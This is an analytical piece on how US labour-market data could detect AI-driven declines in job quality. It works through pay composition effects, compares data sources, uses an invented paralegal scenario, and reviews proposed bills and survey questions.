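Average weekly pay in the most AI-exposed US industries rose by 8.5 percent from fall 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationwide, according to the Dallas Express, a local news site reporting on research by the Dallas Fed. Pay in computer systems design rose by 16.7 percent. The Dallas Fed notes that pay held up even as employment of young workers fell. Its explanation is that AI can replace textbook knowledge but makes experience more valuable.

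That may well be true, but average pay would also rise if employers simply hired fewer juniors. In this example, twenty juniors who would have joined software firms take jobs in shops instead, and nobody else's pay changes:

| | Usual hiring | Fewer juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Senior software staff, at $3,000 a week | 60 | 60 |
| Junior software staff, at $1,500 a week | 40 | 20 |
| Average pay in software | $2,400 | $2,625 |
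| Existing shop staff, at $1,000 a week | 100 | 100 |
| New shop staff, at $800 a week | 0 | 20 |
| Average pay in shops | $1,000 | $967 |
| Average pay of all 200 people | $1,700 | $1,630 |

No software worker got a raise, and twenty people earn $700 a week less than they would have. Average pay across all 200 people is 4 percent lower. But average pay rises by 9.4 percent in software and falls by 3.3 percent in shops, so someone comparing the two would wrongly conclude that AI raised exposed workers' pay by almost 13 percentage points.

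Average pay in software can rise even when firms cut pay. If the firms also reduce everyone's pay by 2 percent, the average still rises to about $2,573, 7 percent above where it started.

Researchers can detect that cut by holding the mix of workers fixed. If seniors make up 60 percent of workers and juniors 40 percent in both periods, average pay falls 2 percent, from $2,400 to $2,352. This method requires data on experience or age as well as pay. It still misses the twenty people in the shops, who would appear only in data that follow a graduating class.

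## Combining sources to detect a decline early

No data source records all four symptoms of declining job quality. In the table below, "directly" means the source measures the symptom itself, and "indirectly" means researchers must infer it, for example from a move to a lower-paying industry. Underemployment has two columns because measuring time-related and skill-related underemployment requires different data.

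| | Time-related underemployment | Skill-related underemployment | Skill downgrading | Task fragmentation | Income volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | Directly | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | Indirectly |
| LEHD | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | Indirectly |
| Payroll company records | Indirectly | No | Indirectly | No | Directly, within one job |
| Freelance platforms | No | No | Indirectly | Directly | Indirectly |
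| Bank accounts | No | No | No | Indirectly | Directly |
| Contractors' tax forms | No | No | No | Indirectly | No |
| Job postings | No | No | Indirectly | No | No |
| Surveys of working conditions | Indirectly | Directly | Directly | Indirectly | Indirectly |

The sources also differ in how soon results come out and whom they cover.

| | Delay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CPS | A few weeks | About 60,000 households |
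| LEHD | Four to nine months | Nearly all employees, no freelancers |
| Payroll company records | About six weeks for ADP | Employees of one company's clients |
| Freelance platforms | No fixed schedule | Users of one platform |
| Bank accounts | No fixed schedule | Customers of one bank |
| Contractors' tax forms | One to two years | Contractors with large enough payments |
| Job postings | Days | Jobs that employers advertise online |
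| Surveys of working conditions | Months, with years between European waves | Workers in general, few in any one occupation |

The delay for LEHD is given as a range because the sources disagree. Beech puts it at four to six months, while Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, puts it at about three quarters (nine months) for the public tables. One may be counting from the start of the quarter and the other from the end.

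Task fragmentation is the least visible sign of declining job quality. Platforms record it only for work sold on their own sites, and no source measures it well inside a firm.

Coverage is worst for freelancers whose clients are small and pay them directly. A bookkeeper, for example, might earn $1,500 a year from each of eight local shops. No employer or platform reports the payments, and each client pays less than the new $2,000 threshold for tax forms. CPS interviewers record the bookkeeper as self-employed but don't ask about earnings. The $12,000 should appear on the bookkeeper's tax return, but only as a yearly total that researchers can't use until a year or more later. The bank has a record of each payment but not of the bookkeeper's occupation. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, the economist Liya Palagashvili asked for a timely measure of new one-person businesses, according to Roll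 Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Such a measure would show how many people start working this way, but not how much they earn.

### Telling an AI-driven decline from a recession

A fall in one measure could have many causes, but the causes should leave different patterns across sources:

| | AI-driven decline | Recession | Ordinary job changing |
|---|---|---|---|
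| Hiring | Falls in exposed occupations, most for beginners | Falls in most occupations | Steady, as employers replace people who leave |
| Layoffs and benefit claims | Little change at first | Rise quickly | Little change |
| Short hours because of slack work | More common in exposed jobs | More common almost everywhere | Little change |
| Pay after moving to a new job | Often lower, in a less exposed industry | Lower for many who were laid off | Usually higher |
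| Duties in job ads | Fewer tasks that AI can do | Little change | Little change |
| Same occupation at firms with and without AI | Worse at firms that use AI | Similar at both | Similar at both |

Comparing the same occupation at firms with and without AI is probably the best early test, because a recession should hurt both groups. The comparison is imperfect because firms may adopt AI while already expanding or restructuring. Humlum and Vestergaard made this comparison in Denmark and found no difference in hiring of young people up to 2024. US researchers can't yet do the same on a large scale.

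The kind of knowledge a job needs is another clue. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that depend on formal, written-down knowledge, and risen among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. This pattern fits what language models do well. But recessions also tend to hurt beginners most, so the age difference alone is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

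Employers might also use a recession to make cuts that AI had already made possible, and the effects of the two would be hard to separate until the economy recovered. If hiring then returned everywhere except in occupations exposed to AI, AI would be a likely cause, but that evidence would come too late to serve as an early warning.

Any early signal will probably be faint. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as small and somewhat mixed. Requiring agreement between sources helps with faint signals. Imagine three sources that each give a false alarm in 10 percent of quarters and detect a real decline 70 percent of the time. If researchers act only when at least two of the three agree, the chances become:

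- False alarm: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent
- Real decline detected: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 78 percent

The rule is better on both counts, but only if the sources' errors are independent. Studies of payrolls, job ads and household surveys often use the same AI exposure scores, so one bad score could cause a false alarm in all three.

### Two years in one occupation

In this invented example, the US has 300,000 paralegals, and law firms start using AI to draft documents in January 2027. The publication dates are based on current delays in releasing data.

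| What happens | When it starts | Source | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms draft documents with AI | January 2027 | AI usage logs | Spring 2027 |
| Firms advertise fewer junior jobs, and the ads mention drafting less | April 2027 | Job postings | Within days, with a clear trend by summer |
| The number of paralegals aged 22 to 25 falls | July 2027 | Payroll company records | September 2027 |
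| New graduates take lower-paid jobs elsewhere | July 2027 | LEHD | January to June 2028 |
| Some experienced paralegals lose hours | October 2027 | CPS | November 2027 |
| Firms pay contractors for each document they check | January 2028 | Contractors' tax forms | Late 2029 or 2030 |

The usage logs would change first, but they would show only that people were using AI for legal drafting. Job postings would give the first sign of harm. By the fall of 2027, researchers would have good evidence that firms were hiring fewer beginners, but almost none about job quality.

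The CPS figures would come out quickly but include too few paralegals. A sample of 50,000 workers would contain about 94 of them, so if 5 percent lost hours, about five people would report it. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7 percent of the ADP sample, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*. If the same share of paralegals were that age, the CPS sample would include about seven young paralegals, while an ADP sample of 4 million would include over 500.

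The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly employer survey of jobs and wages by occupation would be too slow to help. The figures published in spring 2028 would be for May 2027, before the number of young paralegals began to fall. Later editions would show the decline only gradually, because each pools three years of data. If everyone who didn't get a paralegal job found other work, the unemployment rate might not change over the two years.

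### What a single index would hide

A composite index that combined pay, hours, skill use and stability into one number would be easier to report than four separate series, and it might get more attention from politicians. But the result depends on the weights. Suppose each measure starts at 100, and a year later pay is at 108, hours at 100, skill use at 88 and stability at 104. With equal weights, the index would still be 100, but if skill use counted twice as much as each of the other measures, it would fall to 97.6.

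| Weighting | Index after a year |
|---|---|
| All four equal | 100.0 |
| Pay 40%, the others 20% each | 101.6 |
| Skill use 40%, the others 20% each | 97.6 |

The same jobs appear to have stayed level, improved or got worse depending on the weights given to pay, income stability and skill use, and no data can settle which weights are right. With equal weights, higher pay and steadier income hide a 12 percent fall in skill use. That trade might suit a worker with a mortgage but not one who hoped to learn a profession.

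A monthly index would be even worse, because hours are available every month but surveys measure skill use at most once a year. Until the next survey, the index would have to reuse the old skill-use figure of 100 and, with equal weights, would rise to 103. Publishing the four series side by side, each dated and broken down by age and occupation, would work better for early warning.

### Hours, job titles and AI use in wage records

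Adding hours and occupation to employers' quarterly wage reports would probably help most. LEHD could then distinguish a pay cut from a shorter week or a move to less skilled work for nearly every employee. Washington state already requires employers to report occupation codes, and a growing number of states collect extra details such as job titles or hours. States run the system, so the federal government can't change the forms itself. It could pass a law requiring the new fields, pay states to modernize, or write a model for them to copy, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). A draft from the House Appropriations Committee for fiscal year 2027 recommends that the Labor Department develop common standards.

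Goldschlag suggests instead taking occupations from people's income tax returns and matching them to wage records. This would spare employers the work, but it wouldn't provide hours.

Goldschlag also proposes linking the Census Bureau's surveys of firms' AI use to LEHD, which the Bureau also holds. Researchers could then compare hiring and pay at firms that use AI and at similar firms that don't. The main weakness is that few firms answer. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey contacts about 200,000 firms at a time, and 20,000 to 30,000 (10 to 15 percent) respond. The Annual Business Survey is larger, but its AI data are about two years old when they come out, and it doesn't ask about AI every year.

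Goldschlag would add the National Directory of New Hires to detect changes sooner. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and states pass the records on to the directory at least twice a month. Combined with data on occupations, these records could show a hiring freeze among junior paralegals within a month or two, without relying on data from one payroll company's clients.

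### New survey questions for workers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics will start following a new group of young Americans in 2027 for its National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, which interview the same people repeatedly over decades. The Foundation for American Innovation has drafted questions on how often participants use AI, what their employer's AI policy is, and whether AI has changed their tasks. The Bureau was already designing the questionnaire in June 2026 and planned a trial run that year, so there was little time to add these questions. The survey would be excellent for learning how AI affects careers but of little use as an early warning, because its first interviews can't show a change.

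The foundation proposes adding three monthly questions to the CPS: whether people use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. A longer yearly supplement would ask about time saved, tasks handed to AI and the size of people's teams. The answers would be in the same records as hours and pay, so researchers would no longer have to guess from someone's occupation whether they use AI.

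Neither set of questions covers job quality well. Both measure whether AI has changed a person's tasks, but not whether the new tasks need more or less skill, or whether the person still does a piece of work from start to finish. Two more questions in the yearly supplement would cover much of what is missing.

### The research hub and two Senate bills

The Labor Department has announced plans for an AI Workforce Research Hub to publish regular analyses with the statistical agencies. The hub was still a plan in August 2026, according to Beech.

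The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, introduced in December 2025, would require the department to set up the hub within 90 days. AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the bill, contains several other measures:

- The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would add or improve AI questions in five surveys, including the CPS, within a year.
- The Census Bureau would track moves between jobs for at least 15 occupations, or explain why it couldn't.
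- Employers announcing a mass layoff would have to state whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses.

Tracking moves between occupations could reveal skill downgrading, such as paralegals becoming shop assistants. The layoff notices would be of little use for measuring job quality, since they cover only people who lose their jobs and would rely on employers to judge their own motives for the layoffs.

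The bill authorizes $2 million for consultation and workshops, $6 million for up to 20 technical experts, $7 million for prizes for measuring what AI can do, and $7 million for voluntary data sharing. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) reports another $6 million for a forecasting competition. The total is $28 million over five years. The hub, the job-move series and the survey questions, which matter more for detecting a decline, would get no new money. The bill had a Senate hearing in July 2026 but had not become law.

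In April, Senators Warner and Budd introduced a narrower bill, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which went to committee. It would let AI companies and their business customers voluntarily give the Labor Department aggregate data on what people use AI for, broken down by place and age group. The data would have to be at least 91 days old. The bill doesn't specify any funding.

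Voluntary reporting would make trends harder to track. The department couldn't reveal which company supplied which data, so if a firm popular with programmers joined, coding would seem to have become more common. The bill also bars companies from submitting data on particular employers, so the data couldn't be linked to wage records. Its most useful provision for measuring job quality may be a working group on publishing labor data by age and occupation together.

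### Stanford's monthly indicators

Researchers don't have to wait for Congress, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched its AI Economic Indicators in June 2026 with three dashboards (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). One updates the ADP payroll results every month, and the others track AI adoption and signs of unusually fast economic growth.

The payroll dashboard is the closest thing the US has to an early warning system. It has already shown that employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 is lower for women than for men at every level of AI exposure. But it tracks employment much more closely than job quality. The adoption dashboard shows that even basic facts are uncertain, since two recent surveys found that more people were using generative AI for work and a third found that fewer were.

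The project also depends on ADP's cooperation and on donors. Goldschlag warns that a company can stop sharing data whenever sharing no longer benefits it, which is one reason to want a public version.

### Burden, privacy, budgets and wording

Kertai (2026), in *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data*, opposes new reporting duties for employers, such as those in a proposed New York law. He argues that AI changes tasks before it changes the number of staff, so governments would learn more by expanding existing surveys. That is a good argument against counting only layoffs, but a weaker one against adding hours to wage reports, since most employers already have hours data in their payroll software. Job titles are harder to add, because someone has to match each firm's titles to official occupation codes. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that language models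 could help with this.

More detailed records also make people easier to identify. If a county has one actuary, a table of pay by county and occupation reveals that person's salary. The Census Bureau withholds such figures, which is why about 28 percent of the state-level figures in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey are missing. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by working with the full records in secure facilities, but the public tables will always be least complete for small groups.

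Agencies that added questions without more funding would have to cut something else, and a longer CPS interview could further lower the survey's falling response rate. Linking data the government already holds seems a better use of a tight budget than starting another survey, although it still requires staff and legal agreements.

Survey questions about AI also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services and asked instead about any business function. The share saying yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. A researcher who missed this change and linked the answers to wage records would wrongly count thousands of firms as new AI users. Agencies could prevent this by giving the old wording to half the sample and the new wording to the other half for a few months, then using the difference to adjust the earlier figures.
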